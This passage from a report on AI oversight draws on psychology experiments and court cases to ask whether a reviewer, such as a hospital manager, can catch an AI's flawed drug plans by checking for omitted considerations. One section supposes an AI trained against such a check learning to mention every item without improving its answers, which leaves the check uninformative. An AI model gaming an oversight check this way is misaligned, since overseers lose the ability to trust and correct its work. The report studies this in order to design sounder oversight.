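How much harm an irrelevant consideration does depends on how the overseer uses it. Adding it to a score does little harm, as the calculation based on Dawes's footnote showed. Using it to check for omissions does more, because if the manager's list includes the patient's blood type, the check will flag every good antibiotic plan that leaves it out.

### Facts that seem irrelevant

People can also dismiss a relevant fact they have been given. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) begins with a puzzle from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In a certain city, 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab hits someone at night and drives off, and a witness says it was Green. Tests show that in such light the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Green?

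In a typical sample of 100 cabs from the city, 15 would be Green and 85 Blue. The witness would call 12 of the Green cabs Green, but also 17 of the Blue ones. So only 12 of the 29 cabs the witness calls Green, or 41%, are Green. Across three studies with 147 participants, the median answer and the most common answer were both 80%, which is the witness's accuracy. Most people had ignored the proportion of Green cabs in the city, which statisticians call the *base rate*.

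Bar-Hillel argues that people ignore the base rate because they think it is irrelevant. The published version, *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (1980), explains that people rank information by how relevant it seems and let the more relevant information override the rest. Information seems more relevant if it is about the particular case or looks like a cause of what happened. In the cab problem, the witness saw the cab in question, whereas the city's mix of cabs looks like a coincidence.

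The most direct evidence is a 1976 study by Don Lyon and Paul Slovic, which Bar-Hillel describes. They gave people arguments that only the base rate was relevant, that only the witness was, and that both were. Half chose the witness alone, even though the correct argument was one of the options. In this report's terms, they failed at recognising, which is supposed to be the easy task. Bar-Hillel's own participants never rated relevance, so she had to infer what they thought from their estimates.

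She tested the theory by changing the story and keeping the numbers. In one version, a pumping station has two motors, one of which has caused 85% of past breakdowns and the other 15%. After a breakdown, a device that is right 80% of the time identifies the second motor as the cause. Here the base rate seems to describe the motors themselves, since one is evidently in worse shape. The median estimate of the probability that the second motor was at fault was 40%, almost exactly right. But changing the story did not work reliably. In seven problems designed to make the two pieces of information seem equally relevant, median answers ranged from 38% to 75%, and the most common answer overall was still 80%.

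These experiments also give Dawes some support. In another version, two witnesses who were right 80% and 70% of the time both said Green, and 24 of 29 people answered 75%, halfway between the two. If the witnesses judged independently, their agreement should count for more than either report alone. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives 90% ignoring the mix of cabs and 62% including it. So people left out the mix of cabs, which was relevant, and also combined the witnesses' reports badly.

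A manager could easily make the same mistake about a diagnosis. Symptoms and test results seem relevant because they describe the patient. The manager might overlook how rare the disease is, because that is a fact about the population, even though it may matter more than the test.

### Which cards to turn over

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle in which judging what is relevant is harder than judging the answer. Evans and Johnson-Laird (2003) describe a standard version in *Peter Wason (1924–2003)*. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, D, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The task is to say which cards one needs to turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four.

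The A and the 7 are worth turning, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The D can't break the rule, which is only about vowels, and neither can the 4, because a consonant on the back would be allowed. Nearly everyone chooses the A and some add the 4, but few choose the 7.

If someone turned over the 7 and showed an A, almost everyone would see without help that the rule was false. But people fail to see that the 7 is relevant. Some stick to their choice even after seeing the other side of the card. Wason and Jonathan Evans reported that participants might accept what a card showed "but then deny its relevance". Relevance-level oversight depends on the opposite, that people can tell what to look at even when they can't tell what it means for the answer.

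Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995), in *Relevance theory explains the selection task*, put the usual success rate at only around 10%. It depends heavily on the rule, however. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, combined 228 experiments:

| Kind of rule | Experiments | Chose the two right cards |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract, such as letters and numbers | 104 | 19% |
| Everyday, such as places and means of transport | 44 | 29% |
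| Duties and permissions, such as a drinking age | 80 | 64% |

These percentages somewhat overstate how well people did, because they count only people who made one of the four most common selections. In one abstract experiment with 351 participants, 20 (6%) chose exactly the right two cards.

Psychologists first thought that familiar content made the puzzle easier. In a 1971 experiment, Wason and Diana Shapiro used the rule "Every time I go to Manchester I travel by train", and most people correctly chose the Manchester and car cards. But Sperber and colleagues explain that other researchers could not replicate the result, and that people also did well with some unfamiliar rules, provided the rules concerned duties or permissions. In the best-known example, participants play a police officer enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and they have to check the beer drinker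 and the 16-year-old. Their task is to find who is breaking the rule, not to judge whether it is true.

That is encouraging for omission checks, which also look for violations of a given rule. Suppose any plan using a drug cleared by the kidneys must state the patient's kidney function. Going by these results, the manager has a decent chance of realising that they should check the plans that use such drugs and the plans that don't state kidney function. But somebody else has to supply the rule. A manager who has to work out which evidence bears on a plan's safety is more like the person looking at letters and numbers.

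Evans thought that most people who attempt the puzzle don't reason about it and just choose the cards that seem relevant. Sperber and colleagues developed this into a theory in which people draw testable consequences from the rule in the order they come to mind, stop once the rule seems relevant enough, and pick the cards that test those consequences. If so, people should do well on any subject when the wording brings the rule-breaking case to mind, and four experiments supported this. Changing the rule to "if P, then not Q" had already raised success to about 60%, because the right cards are then the two the rule mentions. People's sense of relevance seems to depend on the wording, and whoever writes a plan or explains a list of considerations chooses the wording.

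Sperber and colleagues also object that the puzzle makes people look worse than they are. It asks for all the relevant cards and no others, which is more than ordinary checking requires. Suppose the A card has a chance *p* of breaking the rule and the 7 card, independently, a chance *q*. Someone who turns over only the A will be wrong when it passes and the 7 would have failed, so they will be right with probability

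1 − (1 − *p*)*q*

If *p* and *q* are both one half, they are right 75% of the time, and never do worse than that as long as the A is at least as likely as the 7 to break the rule. Usually the obvious card is the better one to check. To find out whether all ravens are black, it makes more sense to look at ravens than at things that aren't black. Oaksford and Chater (1995) go further in *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task* and define a card's relevance by how much information one can expect from turning it.

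This reply works well in ordinary life, but it depends on where the faults are. If the A card has a 10% chance of breaking the rule and the 7 card has a 50% chance, someone who checks only the A is right 55% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. An overseer could do as badly if an AI had become good at avoiding mistakes in the places people usually check.

### Considerations that change direction

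Ross held that a consideration always counts in the same direction. Dancy's *holism* about reasons is the view that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. For example, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but Dancy thinks there is no reason at all to do so if it turns out that they stole it from a library. In another of his examples, that something looks red is usually a reason to think it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to think it isn't.

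A generalist, someone who thinks morality rests on general principles, can reply that Dancy has described the consideration too loosely. The reason to return the book is that you borrowed it from its rightful owner, and that is always a reason to return it. Dancy answers that this confuses a reason with the conditions that allow it to be a reason. The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge instead accept that reasons can vary from case to case, but argue that the variation may still follow principles, since "return what you borrow unless the lender stole it" is a principle too.

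These replies may rescue moral principles, but they don't help the manager much, because both require someone to know the exceptions. To say correctly how weak kidneys affect the case for an ACE inhibitor, the manager would have to know which kidney diseases the drug treats and when the kidneys are too weak for it. A list of considerations with that much detail would contain a good part of a doctor's training. Holism, however, requires only that a feature *can* change direction, so a holist could think that cruelty counts against an act in nearly every case. An overseer needs to know how often considerations change direction, and a philosophical argument can't settle that.

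Shelly Kagan's 1988 article "The Additive Fallacy" is about how people find out what matters. Philosophers often do this by comparing two cases that differ in a single factor. James Rachels, for example, imagined one man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and another who plans to do the same but finds the child already drowning and just watches. The two seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

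Kagan replies that this works only if each factor adds a fixed amount to the moral status of an act, whatever the other factors are. Factors might instead multiply, or one might cancel another's effect. If someone is trying to murder you, you may be permitted to push them into a pit, and equally permitted to say nothing as they walk into it. The difference between doing harm and allowing it doesn't seem to matter here, but it could matter a great deal when the other person is innocent. So an overseer who sees that a factor makes no difference to one pair of plans can't conclude that it is irrelevant to another pair.

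Dawes can accept this and still defend adding up the factors, because a sum is often a good approximation even when the true rule multiplies them, as it was for the ellipses. But each property of an ellipse always pushed its value in the same direction, whatever the other properties were, as conditional monotonicity requires. Adding up works much less well when a factor helps in one setting and harms in another.

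### When exactly one factor must hold

The extreme case is one where an answer is good only if exactly one of two factors is present. Suppose a patient needs a blood thinner, and either of two similar drugs will do. A plan with neither leaves the patient at risk of a clot, and a plan with both risks serious bleeding. Suppose also that half of all plans include drug A and half include drug B, independently of each other, so that these four kinds of plan are equally common:

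| | Without drug B | With drug B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without drug A** | Bad | Good |
| **With drug A** | Good | Bad |

Half the plans with drug A are good, and so are half the plans without it. The same is true of drug B. Each drug therefore has zero correlation with whether a plan is good, and so does any weighted sum of the two. Someone who checked the records one factor at a time would conclude that neither drug mattered, although the two together determine whether a plan is good.

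The correlation is zero only because each drug appears in exactly half the plans. If drug B appears in a share *q* of them, then including drug A changes the chance that a plan is good by 1 − 2*q*. When each drug appears in only a tenth of plans, each correlates .62 with a good plan, and their sum correlates .88. Dawes's method then works very well on average, but the sum is highest for the plan with both drugs, which is dangerous. Only one plan in 100 includes both, so this mistake hardly affects the correlation.

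Recoding can fix this, as Dawes suggested for doses. "The plan includes exactly one blood thinner" always counts in a plan's favour, and anyone who knows which drugs are blood thinners can check it. But they have to know that the two drugs do the same job, and it isn't clear that laypeople would think to look for such a pattern.

People find the pattern hard to work with even when it is stated outright. Evans and Johnson-Laird describe another of Wason's puzzles, which uses a black diamond, a white diamond, a black circle and a white circle. The experimenter has chosen one colour and one shape, and any design with exactly one of these is a "THOG". People are told that the black diamond is a THOG. Most say that the white circle isn't one and that there is no way to tell about the other two. But the black diamond can be a THOG only if the experimenter chose black and circle, or white and diamond.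 Either way, the white circle also has exactly one of the chosen features, so it is a THOG. The other two aren't, because one has both features and the other has neither.

In milder versions, one factor determines whether another matters. *The utilization of configural indicators in decision making* describes a laboratory task with three cues. When the third cue has one value, the first cue is 90% valid and the second is no better than chance. When the third cue has its other value, the validities of the first two are swapped. If both values are equally common, the first cue would look 70% valid to someone who considered it alone, although it is 90% valid in half the cases and no better than chance in the rest. The third cue might predict nothing on its own, but people need it to know which of the other two to rely on.

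It is unclear how common such interactions are outside the laboratory. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) had two stockbrokers rate the growth prospects of stocks on 11 factors, and found that for both, the effect of one factor depended substantially on others. Ganzach, who used data that Goldberg supplied, notes that researchers often say experts judge this way and novices simply add the factors up. But experts may see interactions where there are none, or respond badly to real ones. The nonlinear part of the judgments made by Goldberg's clinical psychologists added very little to their accuracy.

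The success of Dawes's formulas suggests that interactions strong enough to reverse a factor's direction are uncommon in the areas he studied. But researchers who want to predict marks or diagnoses tend to choose cues that predict something individually, such as test scores, so they would seldom include a pair of factors like the two blood thinners. Medicine has such pairs, and prescribers have to learn many of them one at a time.

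An overseer doesn't have to judge relevance by correlation, which is an advantage over the person searching the records. A manager who knows that the patient is at risk of a clot can see that blood thinners matter without any statistics. But the manager may not know that adding a second blood thinner does harm. If they check only whether the plan addresses the risk of clots, they will catch a plan that omits it but approve one that prescribes two blood thinners.

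## The view that such judgments can reject an answer but not approve it

According to the middle view, an overseer should expect only to stop some bad plans, not to identify good ones. For example, a manager might reject a plan for ignoring the risk of clots, but then approve one that prescribes two blood thinners. A good plan has to deal properly with everything that matters, so the manager can reject a plan after finding a single failure. Finding that failure requires knowing about only one thing that matters, whereas approving a plan requires knowing everything that matters and how to weigh it all.

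This view requires less of an overseer than Dawes's does, because the overseer needs neither weights nor a complete list of considerations. But an answer that ignores a relevant consideration isn't always defective. A doctor who forgets to check a patient's kidney function may still prescribe the right dose by luck.

Judges have long practised this kind of oversight through judicial review. A judge examines a government decision that someone has challenged, often knowing far less about the subject than the officials who made it.

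### Highways and seat belts

In 1969 the US Secretary of Transportation, John Volpe, gave final approval for a six-lane highway through Overton Park in Memphis. The highway would have destroyed 26 of the park's 342 acres and cut the zoo off from the rest of the park. Congress had forbidden him to fund a highway through a public park if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative, and he never explained why he thought there was none.

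In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court told lower courts reviewing such a decision to ask whether the official had considered "the relevant factors" and whether he had made "a clear error of judgment", but not to substitute their own judgment for his. Volpe's lawyers had defended the highway with sworn statements written for the lawsuit. The justices thought these an inadequate basis for review and sent the case back for a fuller examination. In 1973 Volpe concluded that he could not approve the route after all, and nobody ever built a highway through the park.

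The justices did address weight, inferring that Congress wanted officials to treat parkland as paramount. Building through a park is nearly always cheaper and forces nobody out of their home, so Congress would have had no reason to pass the law if those advantages counted as much as parkland. The justices took this weight from a statute rather than working it out themselves, much as a hospital manager could apply a doctor's written rule that patients with severe kidney failure must not have metformin.

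The U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983) is the clearest example of an omission check. In 1977 the government required carmakers to fit new cars with airbags or automatic seat belts, which protect people without any action on their part. It expected 60% of new cars to have airbags. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, mostly belts that owners could easily detach and leave off. The road safety agency decided that the rule might bring little benefit for its cost of about $1 billion, and withdrew it.

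The justices did not need to know how many lives the rule would save to reject the agency's decision to withdraw it. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have required airbags, which it still considered effective. Its explanation contained "not one sentence" about that option. In court, the rule's opponents offered reasons against airbags, such as the difficulty of fitting them in small cars, but the justices refused to consider these because the agency had not given them when it made the decision. They sent the matter back, and the agency remained free to withdraw the rule again if it could explain why.

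Pierce (2026) quotes the test from the case. A decision normally fails if officials relied on factors that Congress did not intend them to consider, or "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem". It also fails if their explanation contradicts the evidence, or is too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference in view. A judge has to understand some of the evidence to apply the last two grounds.

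The votes suggest that it is harder to judge whether an agency has dealt adequately with a consideration than to notice that it has ignored one. All nine justices had read the same documents, and all agreed that the agency was at fault for ignoring airbags. They split five to four over detachable automatic belts, which the agency had discussed. The majority thought the agency had overlooked inertia, since a driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, but an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it again. The four dissenters thought the agency's explanation was "by no means a model" but good enough.

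The justices didn't have to be engineers to see that airbags were relevant, because the agency's own findings showed it. They added that officials don't have to discuss every alternative anyone could think of. *Responding to Alternatives*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that courts still lack a consistent way to decide which alternatives officials must answer. This matters because the Supreme Court relied on the duty to consider alternatives when it blocked the Trump administration from ending DACA, a programme that shields some immigrants from deportation.

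A decision that survives this kind of review may still be bad. In *Business Ass'n of University City v. Landrieu*, a judge had "serious doubt" that the federal housing department was wise to approve a project in West Philadelphia, but wrote that its wisdom was not the issue. Bolinder (2026) says that courts should leave even an unwise decision alone if the agency has explained it and connected it rationally to the purpose of the law.

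### A supermarket and a road

English judges separate relevance from weight more sharply. In the early 1990s, three companies wanted to build a supermarket in Witney, a congested town in Oxfordshire with only one bridge over its river. Tesco offered £6.6 million for a new road with a second crossing. A planning inspector recommended Tesco's site, but the Secretary of State for the Environment chose Tarmac's. He thought a supermarket would add too little traffic for the road to count for much. Tesco argued in court that he had failed to take account of its offer.

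In *Tesco Stores Limited v. Secretary of State for the Environment and Others* (1995), which Tesco lost in the House of Lords, Lord Keith said that courts decide which considerations are relevant. If a minister ignores one because he wrongly thinks it irrelevant, he has to decide again. But the minister decides how much each consideration counts, and Lord Hoffmann added that he may give a relevant consideration "no weight at all" if he has rational planning reasons.

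So a minister acts unlawfully if he forgets about the road, but not if he considers it and gives it no weight, even if he would choose the same site either way. A judge can tell which happened only from what he wrote. In Tesco's case, the minister's letter said that the company's offer "cannot be treated" as a reason for granting permission. Tesco thought this meant he believed he was not allowed to consider the offer, but the judges thought it meant his own policy gave the offer little or no weight. A hospital manager reading a plan that says "renal function reviewed" and prescribes the full dose must likewise judge from the written plan whether its author took renal function into account.

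Tarmac argued for a stricter test of relevance, under which the offer was irrelevant because Tesco's supermarket would have been acceptable without the road. Lord Hoffmann rejected this test because judges could not apply it without first deciding whether the supermarket was acceptable. He held that the offer needed only a slight connection with the supermarket. Judges who use such a loose test will let many bad decisions through, but they could not use a stricter one without judging the answer. Lord Hoffmann acknowledged that Witney would now get a supermarket and no relief road, and he called Tesco's case for the opposite result "perfectly respectable".

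In *Bolton*, another planning case from 1995, the House of Lords held that a minister has to deal only with the main issues in dispute, so judges can rarely infer that he overlooked something just because he didn't mention it. The Law Gazette took the two cases as firm signs that courts should be "extremely unwilling" to interfere with planning decisions. An omission check that flags every unmentioned item is much stricter and will reject more good answers.

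### Leaving relevance to the officials

American judges now leave some questions of relevance to officials too. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects. *NEPA Narrowed* (Dobkin, 2025) explains that agencies have to take a "hard look" at those effects but don't have to choose the least harmful option. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) involved a railway of about 85 miles in Utah that would carry crude oil towards refineries elsewhere. *NEPA Declawed* (Zeeh, 2026) reports that the environmental statement ran to 3,600 pages. An appeals court still found that it said too little about the extra drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other.

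The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) describes how the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. All eight justices who took part sided with the railway. Five said that an agency may draw a "manageable line" around the effects it studies, and that courts "should not micromanage" its choices if they are reasonable. They also thought agencies were "better equipped" than courts to say which facts are relevant to a decision. Judges still interpret statutes without deferring to the agency.

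An overseer who followed this approach would let the AI choose which considerations its plan should cover, and would object only if the choice was unreasonable. That makes sense if the AI knows more than the overseer and can be trusted to choose honestly. But overseers usually want a check because they aren't sure the AI will choose honestly.

The other three justices reasoned more narrowly that the railway board could not lawfully have refused the railway because of what the trains would carry, so the effects of refining the oil could not have changed its decision. By this reasoning, a consideration is relevant only if it could change the answer. That is a good definition, and judges could apply it here because the limits on the board's power were a question of law. To apply it to a dose, a hospital manager would have to know which test results could change that dose.

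After this ruling, courts appear to have rejected far fewer agency decisions. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, count 31 rulings on NEPA by federal appeals courts that year. Agencies won outright in 11 of the 12 rulings after *Seven County* and 11 of the 19 before it. These numbers are small, and the earlier and later cases were about different projects. Even if the change is real, the figures can't show whether judges became worse at catching bad decisions or better at leaving good ones alone, because nobody has an independent record of which decisions were bad.

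Judges may also let a project go ahead after finding a gap in the reasoning behind its approval. Hite (2025), in *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, says that judges ordinarily cancel an unlawful decision but sometimes leave it in force while sending it back for more work. Danko and colleagues discuss three 2025 appeals about remedies, and the judges left the underlying approvals in place in all three. Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, expects *Seven County* to let more projects proceed in this way.

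### Better decisions or longer documents

Rejecting a decision for an omission can do some good if officials then reconsider it, as Volpe did. In *To the Chevron Station* (1990), Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott studied what happened after American appeals courts sent decisions back to agencies. Challengers obtained major changes in about 40% of cases. This shows that reconsidering was often more than a formality, though it doesn't prove that the new decisions were better.

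Rejecting an answer because of the reasons given for it is sometimes only a formality. In 1943 the US Supreme Court set aside an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission because the Commission's stated reasons did not support it. The Commission reached the same result again for different reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

Officials who expect a lawsuit can also protect themselves by mentioning more considerations. Jones Day's *US Supreme Court Instructs Courts to Provide Substantial Deference to Agencies* (2025) quotes the *Seven County* majority's complaint that strict judicial review had led agencies "to prepare ever longer" environmental statements. Dobkin likewise says that litigation made environmental reviews broader and slower. The justices asserted this without measuring it, but a 3,600-page statement that an appeals court still found incomplete is consistent with their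 complaint.

A longer document may still reflect a better decision. The board approved the Utah railway on conditions meant to reduce environmental harm, and some of the 3,600 pages may have helped it write those conditions. To find out whether review improves decisions, researchers would have to compare how similar projects turned out with and without it, because page counts and win rates don't measure that. An AI has a stronger incentive to write more than an agency does, because an agency has to pay staff to write each extra page, while an AI can easily add a paragraph about the kidneys whether or not it has adjusted the dose for them.

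### Judging the method and not the conclusion

Judges who decide whether a jury should hear an expert witness face a similar problem. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed birth defects on the morning sickness drug Bendectin. The Supreme Court told federal judges to examine an expert's "principles and methodology", not the conclusions. It suggested asking whether the theory is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the technique is wrong, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, wrote that he was "at a loss to know what is meant" by the claim that a theory's scientific status depends on its falsifiability, meaning whether a test could prove it wrong, and that he suspected some other judges would be too.

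Four years later, the Court conceded that method and conclusion are hard to separate. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed PCBs, toxic chemicals he had worked with. His experts cited studies in which infant mice injected with PCBs developed tumours. Scientists often extrapolate from animals to people, so a judge who looked only at the general method might have let the experts testify. But the mice had received massive doses and developed a different type of cancer. The Court said that conclusions and methodology "are not entirely distinct from one another", and that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between it and the data is too big. To see this gap, a judge has to know that the dose and the type of cancer affect whether a result in mice applies to the patient, and so is already assessing the conclusion.

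Many judges lack the knowledge to apply the *Daubert* criteria. In *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 American state judges. Most supported the role *Daubert* gave judges and thought the criteria useful, but only 5% clearly understood falsifiability and only 4% error rates. Roughly 70% understood peer review and roughly 80% understood general acceptance, which the judges gave the most weight.

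The Supreme Court had supplied the criteria, so these judges did not have to think of them. They could agree that error rates matter without knowing what an error rate is, just as a hospital manager might agree that kidney function matters without knowing what it is. They best understood the two criteria that let a judge rely on what other scientists think. But the survey tested whether judges could explain the criteria, not how they ruled. An omission check only requires a judge to notice that an expert hasn't given an error rate, and a judge who can't explain error rates may still notice that.

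### What a flag and a pass are worth

In an invented example, an AI writes 1,000 answers, 300 of them bad, and an omission check flags 40% of the bad answers and 5% of the good ones. It therefore flags 120 bad answers and 35 good ones. An overseer would learn more here from a flag than from a pass. A flag raises the chance that an answer is bad from 30% to 77% (120 of 155), while a pass lowers it only to 21% (180 of 845).

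More generally, let *b* be the share of answers that are bad, *h* the share of bad answers that the check flags, and *f* the share of good answers that it flags. The share of flagged answers that are bad is

*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

and the share of passed answers that are bad is

*b*(1 − *h*) / (*b*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*))

| Situation | Answers that are bad | Bad answers flagged | Good answers flagged | Flagged answers that are bad | Passed answers that are bad |
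|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original check | 30% | 40% | 5% | 77% | 21% |
| The AI learns to mention everything in its bad answers | 30% | 5% | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| It does the same in its good answers | 30% | 5% | 0.5% | 81% | 29% |
| The overseer uses a longer list | 30% | 60% | 20% | 56% | 18% |
| The AI makes fewer mistakes | 5% | 40% | 5% | 30% | 3% |

In the second row, the AI has learned to mention every consideration without getting more answers right, as it might if its developers trained it on the check. The check now flags only 5% of bad answers, the same rate as for good ones. The chance that an answer is bad stays at 30% whether the check passes or flags it, so the overseer learns nothing from either result.

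Perhaps more likely, the AI would mention everything in its good answers too. The third row assumes that the check then flags only 0.5% of good answers. Flags are trustworthy again, because 81% of flagged answers are bad, but the check catches only 15 of the 300 bad answers. An overseer who looked only at how often flags were right would think the check was working better than before.

A longer list catches more bad answers, but many of its extra flags are mistakes. In the last row, the check is exactly as good as the original at telling bad answers from good ones, but the AI now gets 95% of its answers right, so most flags fall on good answers. To make flags as trustworthy as they were at first, the overseer would have to cut false flags from 5% of good answers to about 0.6%. If the overseer kept using the same list while AI systems improved, most of the answers they rejected could end up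 being good.

These figures also assume that the overseer discards flagged answers. Suppose that in the original example the overseer returns them to the AI instead. If the AI just adds the missing sentence to each one, all 300 bad answers could be approved. If the AI reconsiders them and corrects half of the 120 bad ones, without spoiling any good ones, 240 bad answers remain.

### When an overseer can trust a rejection

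A checklist is a sound basis for rejecting plans only if neglecting any item on it is nearly always a fault. The manager also has to allow a plan to dismiss an item for a stated reason, as English judges let ministers give a consideration no weight. If a plan leaves kidney function out of the dosing on the grounds that the liver clears the drug, the manager shouldn't reject it for ignoring the kidneys. They may not know whether that claim is true, but they can ask a pharmacist that one question.

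In the court cases, challengers helped the judges find omissions. Residents and conservation groups opposed the highway in Memphis, an insurance company objected when the agency withdrew the car safety rule, and Tesco had lost to a competitor. They all had a reason to search for what the officials had ignored, and the judges only had to recognise the omissions they found. Challengers can have other motives too. Thomas, Howe and colleagues (2026), in *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time*, quote the Supreme Court's remark that people who use environmental law to fight projects "may not always be entirely motivated by concern for the environment". A hospital manager who reads a plan alone has no challenger to point out that it ignores heart rhythm.

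The overseer also needs to know whether a consideration affected the answer. For this reason, judges refuse reasons that lawyers invent after an official has made a decision, though the official can still write a misleading explanation at the time. Unlike a judge, the manager can change the patient's kidney results and ask the AI for a new plan. If the plan says that the dose depends on kidney function, but the dose stays the same when the results go from normal to severe failure, the manager has good grounds to reject the plan. If the dose changes, the manager still can't tell whether either dose is right.

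## Do people notice what a list leaves out?

If no challenger points out omissions, an overseer has to notice them alone. To study how well people do this, psychologists have given them lists with items removed, and have asked them to write a list and then shown them a longer one.

### A fault tree with missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated each branch's share of failures. Other groups did the same with a tree that lacked three of the named branches. If these groups had noticed the gap, they would have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems".

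| Branches removed | What "all other problems" should have received | What students gave it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 47% | 14% |
| Battery, fuel system, engine | 61% | 23% |

With the first shortened tree, people should have assigned another 39 of every 100 failures to "all other problems", but they assigned only another 6. They spread the rest over the branches they could still see, and blamed the battery for 43% of failures instead of 26%. The second shortened tree left out the battery, the most common cause according to people who saw the full tree. People who saw this shortened tree still moved only 15 of the 53 failures from the missing branches to "all other problems".

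Experienced mechanics did better. With three branches missing, they raised "all other problems" by about half as much as they should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about a subject were more accurate and less biased, but still didn't adjust completely.

The hospital manager's task is harder because a treatment plan has no line for what it leaves out. The tree had a line for other causes, which reminded people that there were some, and they only had to say how common those causes were, not name them.

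Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the shortfall. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability). People may file a flat battery under "starting system" when the battery branch is gone (ambiguity). Or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). If ambiguity explains much of the shortfall, people notice more than the table suggests. Credibility would be more worrying for oversight, because people have good reason to assume the same of an AI that is usually right.

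### Listing and recognising one's own aims

People also leave a lot out when they list their own goals. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in choosing a business school. The students then read a master list of about 30 objectives, ticked the ones that mattered, and marked which of those they had already written down. Another group did the same for choosing a summer internship.

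| Decision | People | Objectives ticked | Already on their own list | Only recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school (executive students) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

So people missed just over half of the objectives they later called relevant, and the missed ones were not trivial. The internship students rated the missed objectives 6.8 out of 9 for importance, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had listed. When the executive students ranked their objectives a week later, 35% of them gave first place to an objective they had failed to list. Of the full-time students, who ranked theirs immediately, 10% did so.

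Haste doesn't explain this, because the internship students were choosing an internship at the time, had a week to think, and got a reminder halfway through. If anything, the table overstates how well they did, because they were generous in matching the two lists. One student counted having a "multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" as a chance to meet senior managers.

These students only had to recall their own wishes. A manager also needs medical facts to list the considerations that matter for a drug plan, and would probably miss more than half of them.

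### Prompts that help

In a follow-up study, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked students why they had missed so many objectives when choosing a poster. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, 49% said they had focused too narrowly and 36% said they hadn't thought hard enough. The earlier data seemed to confirm that students focused too narrowly. The researchers sorted the business-school objectives into four categories and found that students had listed an average of 2.6 from the category where they listed most and 0.6 from the one where they listed fewest. An even spread would have given 1.8 and 1.4. Some of that difference would arise by chance, though, because the researchers picked out each student's two categories using these same counts.

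In the main experiment, 295 students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship, and each then received one of six prompts to add more.

| Request | Objectives added |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 |
| Warning that people usually list under half, then "add any" | 2.77 |
| Warning, then "add at least three" | 3.08 |
| Warning, then "add any" under four category headings | 3.56 |
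| Warning, then "add at least six" | 3.90 |
| Warning, then "add at least nine" | 4.87 |

Only 20% of the students who got the plain request added anything. An overseer told to "check that nothing is missing" may therefore do little more than reread the list. The warning accounted for most of the improvement, and a high target helped further. On average, students rated the objectives they added as highly as their original ones.

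Seeing examples first can make people miss more. Bond and colleagues started 158 incoming business students off with either four sample objectives, a set of category headings or a blank page. Those who saw samples missed an average of 10.8 relevant objectives, compared with 7.9 in each of the other groups. The samples seem to have kept their attention on similar objectives. An AI's plan might affect a manager in the same way, since anyone who reads it before asking what is missing starts from the considerations it already covers. Bond and colleagues recommend that people write their own list first and consult a ready-made one last, so the manager would write a list before opening the plan.

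### Why unnamed possibilities count for too little

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a general account of why people underrate whatever a list lumps together as "other". They argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of *support*, or strength of evidence as the person sees it. If *s*(*A*) is the support for description *A* and *s*(*B*) the support for its only alternative, then the judged probability of *A* is

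*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

People usually judge an event more likely when its description spells out what it includes. This is called the *unpacking effect*. For example, "death from a car crash, drowning or any other accident" seems more likely than "death from an accident", though both phrases describe the same event.

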